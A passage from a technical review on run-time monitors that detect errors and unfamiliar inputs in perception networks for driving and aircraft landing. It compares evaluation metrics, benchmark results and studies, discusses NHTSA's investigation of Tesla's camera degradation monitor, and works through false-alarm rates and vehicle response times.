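In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) recommend comparing monitors mainly by the area under this curve, which is the average risk over all thresholds. Unlike AUROC, this area depends on how many errors the network makes. This matters for methods that alter the network, since a method can raise its AUROC by causing additional errors that are easy to detect.

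They found a case where AUROC for errors and average risk disagree. ConfidNet, an add-on that learns to estimate how probable the correct class is, had a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and its average risk was lower, at 6.7% compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet. Average risk has its own drawback for a car, because it includes thresholds that nobody would choose, such as those that reject almost every image.

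### Confidence scores as detectors of failure

Jaeger and colleagues used this measure to compare scores from four research fields that had rarely tested their methods against one another. They used six image collections, including wildlife photographs and microscope images of tissue, and several kinds of shift. No published method beat the maximum softmax probability, the simplest score, across all the collections and shifts. Methods from novelty detection did best mainly on new classes that looked very different from the familiar ones.

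The table shows the average risk for one network, a large model pretrained on other photographs and then trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted, for example by noise or blur | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New varieties of familiar classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Familiar images mixed with new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |

The third row is probably the closest to the case of a pedestrian in unusual clothing, and there the distance score let through more than twice as many errors. It did better in the last row, which covers new classes, but Jaeger and colleagues left out the network's errors on familiar images in that test, so it is close to ordinary novelty detection.

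In their results, mutual information, which is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, was generally no better at finding errors under distribution shift than expected entropy, which is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

Softmax scores can become worse at detecting errors when they are computed at low numerical precision. When a network is very confident, the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1, so many images get the same score. For the large network on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with the usual 32 bits and 0.69 with 16 bits. Developers who use low-precision arithmetic to save time in the car could make the monitor much less effective without changing the detector's accuracy.

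Pohland and Tomlin tested how well their twelve methods detect misclassified images as well as unfamiliar ones. In the table, the number before the slash is the AUROC for separating correctly classified familiar images from misclassified familiar ones, and the number after it is the AUROC for separating correctly classified familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

| Score | Moon | Speed signs | Park |
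|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.91 / 0.76 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
| Softmax with temperature scaling | 0.91 / 0.76 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.87 / 0.56 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.66 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.96 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.54 / 0.97 |
| PaRCE | 0.87 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.58 / 0.98 |

In the park, the nearest-neighbour score found the unfamiliar pavilion almost perfectly but was little better than chance at finding the network's errors on forest and grass. Softmax with temperature scaling did the reverse. PaRCE, the best of the twelve methods at finding the pavilion, had an AUROC of only 0.58 for errors (0.5 is chance). *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several recent studies which found that methods tuned for novelty tend to be worse at detecting failures. The park results fit that pattern, though the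 image sets are small.

### Which question a score answers

Li and colleagues also think that common methods answer the wrong question, but for them the right question is whether an input comes from another distribution. Feature distances measure only how unusual the network's features are, and softmax scores measure only how uncertain the network is about which of its classes to choose. Every softmax-type score they tried did about as well as chance on pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of the network's classes. Adding a feature score to a softmax score did not reliably help.

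The criticisms by Li and colleagues and by Guérin and colleagues partly conflict. A familiar photograph that shows several objects often gets a high uncertainty score, which Li and colleagues count as a failure because the photograph is not novel. For error detection, however, the high score may be right, because the network has a good chance of choosing the wrong object. Softmax scores are therefore mediocre at detecting novelty but rather better at detecting errors.

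The two critiques agree about inputs that the network confidently gets wrong. If the network produces the same features for a dog as for a cat, neither a distance nor a probability computed from those features will reveal a problem.

Li and colleagues also point out that developers build and train networks so that changed conditions, such as fog or a different camera, do not affect the output. The better this works, the less the output can indicate that conditions have changed. Li and colleagues advise developers to decide whether the network should be robust to a change or detect it, because outlier exposure can improve detection but reduce robustness. For a pedestrian detector in light fog, robustness is clearly preferable.

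### Correct by luck

Supporters of novelty detection answer the complaint about false alarms by arguing that a correct output on an unfamiliar image may be luck, and that a safety argument cannot rest on luck. Hodge and colleagues note that developers make safety claims for a defined ODD, and that nobody can assume the guarantees hold outside it. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), on highly automated driving, applies the same reasoning to the training distribution, arguing that developers can no longer ensure safe operation once inputs come from outside it, so the car has to recognise when this happens.

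Simple statistics support the reply. If a detector finds a pedestrian in reflective strips on its first attempt, its failure rate could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 independent trials without a failure.

Cheng and colleagues describe a version of the argument that uses a formal proof. Developers choose a layer of the network and record the smallest and largest value that each unit *i* takes on their data. These values, plus a small margin, give the range [*m*_i, *M*_i]. Software then checks whether any combination of values within these ranges could make the remaining layers produce an unsafe output. If none can, the developers have a proof, but it covers only images whose values stay within the ranges, so a monitor checks each image on the road. If the ranges for two units are 0 to 4 and 1 to 3, an image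 that produces the values 5 and 2 triggers an alarm. The proof does not cover that image, although the network may still give the right answer.

This makes the reply precise. The proof can exclude absurd outputs, but it can't exclude a missed pedestrian. Developers have to specify the unsafe outputs in advance, and they can't include "no pedestrian" because it is the right output on an empty road.

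*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead proposes a monitor that checks whether the internal features on which the network normally relies are present, and discards the prediction if they are absent, however confident it looks. The paper calls inputs without these features "out of model scope". Guérin and colleagues use the same term, but they would count an input as within scope whenever the output is correct, regardless of how the network reached it.

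The reply is persuasive for scenarios in area 3, for which developers by definition have no test results. If they have tested the detector on hundreds of separate foggy drives and it found every person, its success in fog is not luck, but fog is then no longer unknown. However, the reply only justifies alarms that turn out to be unnecessary, and does not address the 49 missed errors on familiar images in the first table.

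*TrustLoRA* (2025) takes a middle position, in which a monitor should reject every object of a new class, because the network cannot classify it correctly, but reject images with changed conditions only if the network gets them wrong. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, propose scoring monitors by the errors they catch but testing them separately on new classes, bad weather, sensor defects and attacks, since a monitor that works for one may fail for another. This seems the best way to test monitors, because an overall error count would hide a complete failure on a rare kind of input.

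### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues' framework assigns each aim to a separate monitor. An ODD monitor checks written rules about the operating conditions. An out-of-distribution monitor examines only the input and compares it with the training data. Any monitor that uses the network's internal values or output is an out-of-model-scope monitor, and developers should judge it by the errors it catches. Softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores are therefore out-of-model-scope monitors, regardless of what their inventors called them. Such monitors cannot distinguish between an unusual image and an ordinary one that the network has misread, because either can produce unusual values in the network.

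Dario and colleagues tried all three monitors in their runway detection experiment. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside a cone of permitted approaches, which extends 3 nautical miles from the runway and limits the aircraft's angles. Over a third of the training images in the public dataset lay outside this cone, so the researchers removed them. Of the other two monitors, one checked the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges, and the other checked whether the logits fell within permitted boxes. The test set had 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that the detector had never processed. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one or placed its box too inaccurately.

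The detector made an error on 20.2% of the images. The table gives percentages of all test images, except in the last column, which is calculated from the other columns.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
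| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, and they mostly caught different ones, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the three types complement each other. Rejecting images at random would give a share of about 20% in the last column, and the ODD and out-of-distribution monitors barely exceeded that. On these images, unusual brightness or approach angle was almost unrelated to the detector's errors. The monitor that used the detector's own logits did considerably better, though most of its alarms were also false.

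In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the same images with fog, noise, blur and excess brightness at three levels. Errors were most common under the strongest noise, where the detector failed on 81.6% of the images. The out-of-distribution monitor caught all of these errors, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught about one in seventeen. The latter may have missed so many because it depends on the network that the noise had disrupted.

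The out-of-distribution monitor achieved its success by rejecting every image. In the densest fog it rejected about 95% of the images, and the detector had been right on 70% of those. Under medium frosted blur it rejected only 19%, about as many as without any blur, and caught less than a sixth of the errors. The monitor seems to have responded to how much a degradation changed its four measurements, and hardly at all to how much the degradation harmed the detector's performance.

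Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for degraded images because such images are rare, but conclude that the monitor discards too many correct outputs for safety-critical use. They chose a simple novelty check to illustrate the framework, so more elaborate monitors might do better.

### From the curve to a safety requirement

Henriksson's doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023), proposes using the risk-coverage curve to link a network's performance to safety engineers' requirements. Engineers usually give each component a requirement and check whether it complies, but accuracy on a test set does not translate into such a requirement. With the curve, they can state the highest risk they will tolerate, and developers can read off how much coverage remains.

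In the invented curve above, the monitor has to reject one image in five to meet a limit of 0.3%. If the braking function needs at least 90% coverage to be useful, the two requirements conflict. The team learns this before release and can then improve the detector, find a better score or narrow the ODD.

In the landing experiment, coverage is 100% and risk 20.2% without a monitor. With only the out-of-model-scope monitor, coverage is 89.4% and risk 18.1%. Adding the ODD and novelty monitors lowers coverage by another 30 percentage points, to 59.2%, but lowers risk only to 17.7%, so the accepted outputs are hardly more reliable. The aircraft would act on fewer wrong outputs in total, but mainly because it would act on fewer outputs.

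In Henriksson's approach, developers vary the permitted distance from the training data and measure the risk at each setting. The resulting curve also depends on the proportions of familiar and unfamiliar images in the test set, as did the figure of 7% for perfect novelty detection. Nobody knows the right proportions for area 3. In Patel and Jung's lidar experiment, the same threshold let through almost twice the share of wrong boxes in rain as in clear weather, which shows how much one point on a curve can move.

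### From error to hazard

So far, every error has counted the same, but few perception errors endanger anyone. If a detector mistakes a face on an advertising hoarding well away from the road for a pedestrian, the car drives on as before. Missing a child stepping off the kerb also counts as one error, but it could lead the car to hit the child.

Suppose a detector makes 100 errors in a month, of which 95 concern hoardings and 5 concern people in the car's path. Monitor A catches all 95 hoarding errors and none involving people, a detection rate of 95%. Monitor B catches all 5 errors involving people and 5 involving hoardings, a rate of only 10%, yet it is the only one that could prevent an injury. Monitor A would still score better on a risk-coverage curve unless developers weighted each error by severity, such as 0 for a distant hoarding and 1,000 for a missed person ahead.

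Cheng and colleagues list four ways a detector can be wrong. It can miss an object, report one that isn't there, assign the wrong class or give the wrong size. Whether any of these is dangerous depends on the situation. Taking a cyclist for a pedestrian may not matter if the car brakes for both, but it could matter if the car predicts their speeds differently. Under the landing experiment's strict rule for boxes, a slightly misplaced box and a missed runway both counted as errors. The danger also depends on how long an error lasts. At 25 mph, a car whose camera records 10 frames a second travels about a metre while a pedestrian goes undetected for one frame, and 22 metres while one goes undetected for two seconds.

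The functional safety standard ISO 26262 already has a scheme for such differences. As Henriksson describes it, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous measures. But the scheme applies to hazards of the whole vehicle, not to individual outputs of a network.

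Ferreira and colleagues show why it is hard to turn a safety objective into a monitoring rule for a camera-based system. For a factory robot with a laser scanner, "do not collide with a human" becomes a simple rule that compares the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle. A camera provides only pixels, and the network is supposed to extract from them the information that the rule needs. If the network misses a child, the monitor has no position or distance from which to calculate the danger. An image-level novelty score may still be high because of something else in the picture, such as an unusual shopfront, but a monitor that uses only that score cannot give the child more weight.

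## How reliable monitors have proved on road scenes

Researchers have tested whether monitors can mark the pixels of an unknown obstacle, reject a box that a detector has drawn around an unknown object, warn that the detector has missed a familiar object such as a pedestrian, or detect that the camera has a poor view. A monitor that does well on one of these tasks can be almost useless on another.

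If the developers knew about the novelties in a test, or similar ones, when they designed the monitor, the result is evidence about area 2 more than area 3, as with PeSOTIF.

### Unknown obstacles, pixel by pixel

If a network labels every pixel, a monitor can give each pixel a novelty score. It can then mark an obstacle that an object detector would not put a box around. Two public benchmarks, Fishyscapes (2019) and SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021), test how well this works.

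One part of Fishyscapes pastes objects such as animals into street scenes from Cityscapes. This gives exact labels, but a monitor may respond to artificial edges or lighting instead of the object. Another part uses real photographs of small obstacles on the road, such as crates and toys. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one set of photographs in which unusual objects can appear anywhere, and a second in which obstacles, some of them small and distant, lie on the road ahead. Scoring in the second set covers only the road area.

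Both benchmarks use FPR95, counted over pixels instead of images. By 2023 the best methods, such as RbA, had brought this below 1% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's road obstacles. That is a good result, but its value depends on where the false alarms lie. If the road fills a million pixels, a rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms. These would be easy to filter out if they were scattered, but in one piece they would form a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, easily large enough to look like an obstacle. Bad weather can also make the rate far higher, as artificial fog did for one of Schmidt and colleagues' two networks.

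Counting pixels gives distant obstacles little weight. A crate that covers 10,000 pixels at 10 metres covers about 400 at 50 metres, because its height and width in the image both shrink to a fifth. If a test contained one crate at each distance, a monitor could flag the whole near crate, miss the far one entirely, and still catch 96% of the obstacle pixels. But a fast car would have time to react only to the far one. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also scores whole obstacles, by how well the flagged region covers each one and how many flagged regions contain no obstacle.

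The organisers of both benchmarks keep the labels of their test images secret, so developers can't tune a monitor on them directly. However, the test images often contain kinds of object that the monitor was trained on. Many of the leading methods use outlier exposure, training on street scenes with objects cut out of COCO and pasted in. COCO includes dogs, cows and sheep, which Fishyscapes also pastes into its scenes. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) extends training with artificial outliers to object detectors.

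Neither benchmark covers the pedestrian in reflective strips. Her pixels have the label "person", a known class, so a monitor that flagged her as unusual would lose points for a false alarm.

### Unknown objects that a detector takes for known ones

To keep a detector from reporting a sheep as a cow, developers add a filter that computes a novelty score for each box and discards boxes that score too high. The usual test is to run the detector and filter on images that should contain no object of any known class, and count every box that passes the filter as an error.

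Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, found that up to 13% of the objects in the "unfamiliar" test sets belonged to classes the detector had been trained on, such as cars. If the detector finds such a car and the filter correctly lets the box through, the benchmark counts this as an error. These test sets first appeared with a filtering method called VOS, and developers of later filters reused them.

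Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes in these images, 130 of them correctly around known objects. The filter passes 95% of the known objects, or about 124, and wrongly passes 40% of the 870 unknown ones, or 348. The benchmark counts both groups as errors, which gives 472 errors and a rate of 47%, when the true rate is 40%. A filter that rejected every unknown object would still appear to fail on 12% of the boxes, because the known objects it correctly passed would count as errors.

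A second flaw is in how developers set the threshold. They usually choose it so that the filter rejects 5% of the boxes in a collection of familiar images, but some of those images contain unlabelled unknown objects, including penguins and camels. If a detector takes a camel for a known class and the filter rejects the box, the procedure counts this correct rejection as a mistake.

A filter allowed to reject 5% of boxes can reject 50 in a set of 1,000. If 20 of those 50 are around unknown objects, such as camels, and the other 980 boxes in the set are around known objects, the filter rejects only 30 known objects, which is about 3% instead of the intended 5%. The threshold is therefore too loose, and more unknown objects pass in the test.

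Both flaws make filters look worse than they are, and Wu and colleagues conclude that earlier methods perform better than their published scores. The first flaw can't explain very poor scores, though, because with the proportions above it adds at most 12 percentage points to the error rate. A filter with a published error rate of 60% would still pass 55% of unknown objects after correcting for it.

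Wu and colleagues also propose fine-tuning the detector itself. They generate images of objects that resemble the known classes but don't belong to them, and train the detector to treat these objects as background. This reduced false boxes on unfamiliar images by 72% to 91%, depending on the detector and its original training data. The reduction was 91% for a YOLO detector trained on BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. They did not need the test sets to generate the fine-tuning images, so the result is better evidence about unseen objects than the result of a filter tuned on similar objects.

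The fine-tuning does not clearly improve safety, however, because the test counts only the boxes a detector reports. A detector that reported nothing would make no errors. Suppose 100 kangaroos stand in front of a car, and the original detector reports 40 of them as pedestrians and ignores 60. After a 90% reduction in false boxes, it reports 4 and ignores 96. Its score is ten times better, but the car now brakes for 4 kangaroos instead of 40. The fine-tuning should at least reduce needless braking for plastic bags and shadows, which the detector is right to ignore. For a solid obstacle, it would be safer to keep the box and change its label to "unknown".

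*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) sorted unknown objects by their similarity to the known classes. Detectors located similar objects more easily than dissimilar ones, but more often mistook them for known objects. A filter helps only with objects that the detector has put a box around, so it helps least with dissimilar ones, even though a novelty score should recognise these most easily.

### Missed people in photographs

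To catch a missed pedestrian, a monitor has to work from the whole image or from the detector's internal features. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor trained specifically to predict such misses. The monitor compares the detector, a large version of YOLOv8, with DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from unlabelled images. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggested checking a conventional detector against a model with different training.

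The monitor converts the detector's internal features into a list of 64 numbers, *e*_p, and DINO's description of the image into another, *e*_w. Its score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

*s*(*x*) = (*e*_p · *e*_w) / (‖*e*_p‖ ‖*e*_w‖).

Training moves the two lists closer together when the detector found every person in the image, and further apart when it missed at least one. The monitor raises an alarm when the score is below 0.843, which corresponds to an angle of about 33 degrees between the lists. Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always nearly at right angles, so an image that produces meaningless features should trigger an alarm by default.

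Zimmermann and colleagues used the COCO photographs that show people, with 64,115 images for training and setting the threshold and 2,693 for testing. They set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, so that the monitor rejects 5% of the images in which the detector found everyone. They applied the same threshold to COCO-O, a collection of six kinds of unusual picture. For the images each monitor accepted, the table gives the percentage of people that the detector found.

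| Monitor | COCO | Rain, snow and fog | Sketches | Average of the six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 24.9 | 29.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| ViM | 65.5 | 67.3 | 34.1 | 32.4 |
| DINO only, trained on misses | 69.1 | 65.2 | 26.3 | 30.0 |
| Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction | 84.5 | 71.4 | 29.5 | 34.2 |

On ordinary photographs, the novelty scores hardly helped. ViM, which measures how far features depart from their usual directions of variation, added about one percentage point to the share of people found. The three novelty scores in the study separated images with misses from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.55, compared with 0.93 for the new monitor. The detector's misses on these images had almost nothing to do with novelty, which is strong evidence against the fourth premise for familiar images.

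The comparison favours the new monitor, because Zimmermann and colleagues trained it on labelled misses, while the novelty scores used only images without misses. They acknowledge this and consider the DINO-only monitor a fairer comparison, since it had the same labels as the new monitor.

The gap narrows on unusual pictures. The nearest-neighbour score had an average AUROC of 0.69 on COCO-O, compared with 0.54 on COCO, and ViM beat the new monitor on sketches. Novelty and error coincide more closely as images differ more from the training data, as supporters of novelty detection would expect. But five of the six kinds of image in COCO-O are cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures and tattoos, which have little relevance to a braking system.

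Rain, snow and fog matter much more, and in those conditions the new monitor reduced the share of missed people in accepted images from 34% to 29%. It was still the best of the methods, but the improvement was only about a quarter as large as on ordinary photographs. The paper's conclusion puts the share of people found at 85% in both familiar and novel conditions, which contradicts its own average of 34.2% for novel conditions.

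Some of the success on ordinary photographs may come from recognising crowds. An image counts as a failure if the detector misses anyone in it. If the detector has a 64% chance of finding each person, independently of the others, it finds everyone in only 11% of images with five people. A monitor could therefore predict many failures from the number of people alone. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the monitor that used only DINO could presumably recognise a crowd too, and it did much worse. On a busy street, a monitor with this definition of failure might raise an alarm in almost every frame because the detector might miss someone far down the pavement.

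The detector also reported only boxes with a score of at least 0.5. Some of the missed people may have had boxes just below that limit. With a lower limit, the detector would have found them without any monitor, but it would also have made more false detections.

Zimmermann and colleagues did not train the monitor on the COCO-O pictures or use them to set its threshold. They did compare alternative designs on those pictures, including different sizes for the lists of numbers, so the test was not completely blind. The monitor also has to run DINO on every image it checks. Zimmermann and colleagues call the extra computation significant and suggest checking only every few frames, but leave measuring the delay to future work.

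### Missed objects in lidar data

COCO doesn't record the distance or path of the people in its photographs, so a test on COCO can't separate dangerous misses from harmless ones. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) came closer to the driving task. It monitored CenterPoint, a network that finds road users in lidar data, on nuScenes recordings. It counted a frame as an error only if the detector missed an object in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. It counted an object as missed if the detector reported nothing of the same class within 3 metres of it.

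Missed objects often stay hidden or poorly visible for a while, so TRIM examines a sequence of frames instead of one. For each frame, it takes 384 channels, or maps of the scene, from two early stages of the detector. It reduces each channel to its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network processes these statistics for four frames, which span 1.5 seconds, and outputs the probability that the detector is missing something in the latest frame.

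The test set has 6,019 frames from 150 recordings, and the detector missed at least one object in 918 of them. TRIM reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same monitor using a single frame and 0.617 for a nearest-neighbour score. A monitor that used the detector's highest confidence did worse than chance, at 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which makes at least one high score more likely.

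The next table shows what an AUROC of 0.704 means in practice. The first two columns come from TRIM's results, and the others are calculated from them and the number of frames.

| Errors caught | False-alarm rate | Frames with correct alarms | Frames with false alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 459 | 1,219 | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 734 | 2,561 | 22% |
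| 90% | 64.2% | 826 | 3,275 | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 872 | 3,872 | 18% |

To catch 95% of the errors, TRIM raised an alarm on 79% of all frames. Those alarms were correct only slightly more often than an alarm on every frame, which would be correct 15% of the time. When set to catch 99% of the errors, every version of the monitor had a false-alarm rate above 90%. Yatbaz and colleagues accept that TRIM cannot work as a standalone alarm and propose using it alongside other evidence.

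They also tested whether TRIM can predict errors. Its full version, which also uses a later stage of the detector, had an AUROC of 0.697 for errors half a second ahead and 0.687 for errors 1.5 seconds ahead, about the same as its 0.692 for the current frame. If the detector misses an object now, it will often still miss it a second later, so these scores do not establish that TRIM gives early warning. To show that, one would have to test TRIM on frames in which the detector has so far found everything.

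The computation is fast. The small network takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Calculating the statistics takes less than a millisecond on an Nvidia RTX 5090, although that is a powerful desktop graphics card.

TRIM's results are much weaker than those of Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction, but the two are hard to compare. The score threshold for CenterPoint's boxes was only 0.1, which had probably already prevented most of the misses that a lower threshold could prevent. Lidar data also differ from photographs, and the size of a crowd is less informative in a narrow corridor. Developers of braking systems should probably expect results closer to TRIM's, because its definition of an error is closer to what matters on the road.

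The TRIM experiment did not deliberately include anything new. The missed objects belong to known road-user classes, and the test and training recordings come from the same dataset. Some of the 150 test recordings show rain, but Yatbaz and colleagues give no separate result for it, and they tested no other dataset or detector. They also compared seven combinations of detector stages on the test set and took their main result from the best one, so the AUROC of 0.704 is probably a little optimistic even for familiar conditions. On the validation data it was 0.736, which shows how much the score can vary between groups of recordings.

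Both monitors depend on the internal features of one trained detector, and retraining the detector changes those features. Henriksson and co-authors studied this dependence in 2019 by comparing two monitors on two image classifiers at successive points in training. The monitors recognised unfamiliar images better as the training improved. Teams that keep improving their networks still have to test the monitor again with each new version.

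### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Published evidence about monitors in production cars is scarce. The most extensive evidence concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies entirely on cameras and requires driver supervision. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it installed what the US road-safety regulator NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. This is a run-time monitor meant to recognise when the cameras have a poor view and warn the driver.

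NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase on 18 March 2026, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

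Tesla began to develop an update to improve the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, so it would probably not have helped in the other six. At the time, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

These crashes do not give a failure rate, because NHTSA selected cases in which something went wrong, which leaves out the times the system warned a driver in time. The number of crashes may also be too low, because Tesla said gaps in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes consistently. The cases do show that a monitor already in use can fail in conditions its makers had anticipated. Low sun and fog are common, and Tesla had built the system to detect poor visibility. In SOTIF terms, the general hazard was in area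 2, although particular combinations of light, dust and traffic may have been unknown.

NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, the next stage of a defect investigation, on the day it closed the first phase. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and adds six more recent incidents that may be related. NHTSA is concerned about the updated system as well as the original.

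NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, requests much of the information that published studies of monitors contain. Tesla must provide the thresholds and the numbers of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of its monitor, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It must also state how many of the training, validation and test examples show fog, glare or airborne dust. Those numbers would help to show whether the crash conditions were rare in the monitor's data, or common but still missed.

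In the letter, NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. Another question is which conditions the system can't recognise at all, which Tesla can answer only for conditions it has identified.

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why, and requests any study of the effect on drivers. It separately asks about Tesla's changes to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more real cases. Uber faced the same trade-off before the Tempe crash, when it delayed braking for fear of false alarms. It is not known whether false alarms also led Tesla to soften its alert.

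Tesla may also have reduced the problem by improving the camera image. In April 2025 it announced "direct photon counting", a way of processing the camera signal that it said eliminates the loss of performance in glare. A better image would help the driving software whether or not the monitor improves. But it could also change the data on which the monitor's thresholds depend, and NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted those thresholds. In the same letter, NHTSA requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone.

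Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, false braking and the details of each crash. The alarm counts were still due on 12 August. The investigation was still open at that point, and none of these documents gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for Tesla's monitor.

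## What an alarm can do for the vehicle and for the safety argument

The fifth premise of the argument for monitors is that the vehicle can respond to an alarm before anyone is harmed. The response must be fast, but it must also be acceptable every time the alarm sounds, so the number of false alarms matters.

### How often an alarm is real

A camera running at 10 frames a second records 36,000 frames an hour. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of them, the car gets 1,800 false alarms an hour. Some monitors had far higher false-alarm rates on road scenes.

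Suppose the perception network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours of driving. The error lasts two seconds, or 20 frames, and the monitor raises an alarm on 90% of those frames. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a given alarm is real is

*P*(danger | alarm) = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

where *π* is the share of frames with a dangerous error (here 20 in 36 million), *d* is the share of those frames that trigger an alarm, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. In 1,000 hours there are 18 real alarms and 1.8 million false ones, so about one alarm in 100,000 is real. A monitor that caught every dangerous frame would produce 20 real alarms instead of 18, which changes almost nothing. Only a much lower *f* would help.

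Developers can filter alarms over time, for example by ignoring them unless five frames in a row trigger one. If false alarms occurred independently in each frame, five in a row would have a probability of 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, and the car would get a false alarm roughly every 90 hours. In 1,000 hours it would get about 11 false alarms, plus the real one, which would almost certainly pass the filter, so about one alarm in 12 would be real.

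But frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so false alarms are not independent. If they come in two-second bursts, the 1,800 flagged frames form 90 bursts an hour, every burst passes the filter, and only about one alarm in 90,000 is real. This is probably closer to what a driver would experience. A filter long enough to remove the bursts would also remove the real error, because it lasts no longer than they do.

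Running the monitor only when its output matters helps more. If the radar reports an object on a collision course for six seconds in an hour, a monitor that checks only those 60 frames raises about three false alarms. But the radar has to detect the object first.

### What the vehicle can do and how long it takes

ISO lists system modification, functional restrictions and handing over authority among the measures for reducing SOTIF risks. A system modification might be a better sensor or a retrained network. A functional restriction might lower the car's top speed or switch a function off in certain conditions. Handing over authority means the driver takes control. Engineers design these measures into a function during development, so an alarm on the road can only trigger a measure that is already in the car.

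The table gives rough times for a car at 25 mph, or about 11 metres a second. The times for switching sensors and for the driver are assumptions, and the braking times follow from the deceleration.

| Response | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to another sensor's output | 0.1 s | 1 m |
| Emergency braking to a stop, at 8 m/s² | 1.4 s | 8 m |
| Gentle braking to a stop, at 2 m/s² | 5.6 s | 31 m |
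| Handover to a driver who needs five seconds | 5 s | 56 m, before any braking |
| Retrain the network and update the car | Weeks or months | Too late for this encounter |

A car with a pedestrian 25 metres ahead travels almost 6 metres while its filter waits for five frames. Emergency braking still stops the car in time, but gentle braking and a handover do not. At 70 km/h, the car travels 10 metres while the filter waits and another 24 during emergency braking, so it cannot stop in time.

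Emergency braking is also the most dangerous response for a car to make by mistake, because someone may be driving close behind. Nobody would accept it with 90 bursts of false alarms an hour. Slowing down slightly is much less dangerous and still useful, since stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A car that has slowed from 25 to 20 mph needs 36% less distance to stop.

The fifth premise is therefore much more plausible for conditions than for objects. Fog or a dirty lens usually lasts for minutes, so the vehicle has time to slow down gradually or call the driver, but it has only two seconds to respond when a person in reflective strips steps off the kerb.

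### An alarm that prevents braking

SMIRK, the open emergency-braking system of Borg and colleagues, uses alarms to prevent braking, which is the opposite of what the argument assumes. When the radar reports an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder tries to reconstruct the image inside the bounding box around the pedestrian. If the reconstruction error is large, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and the car does not brake.

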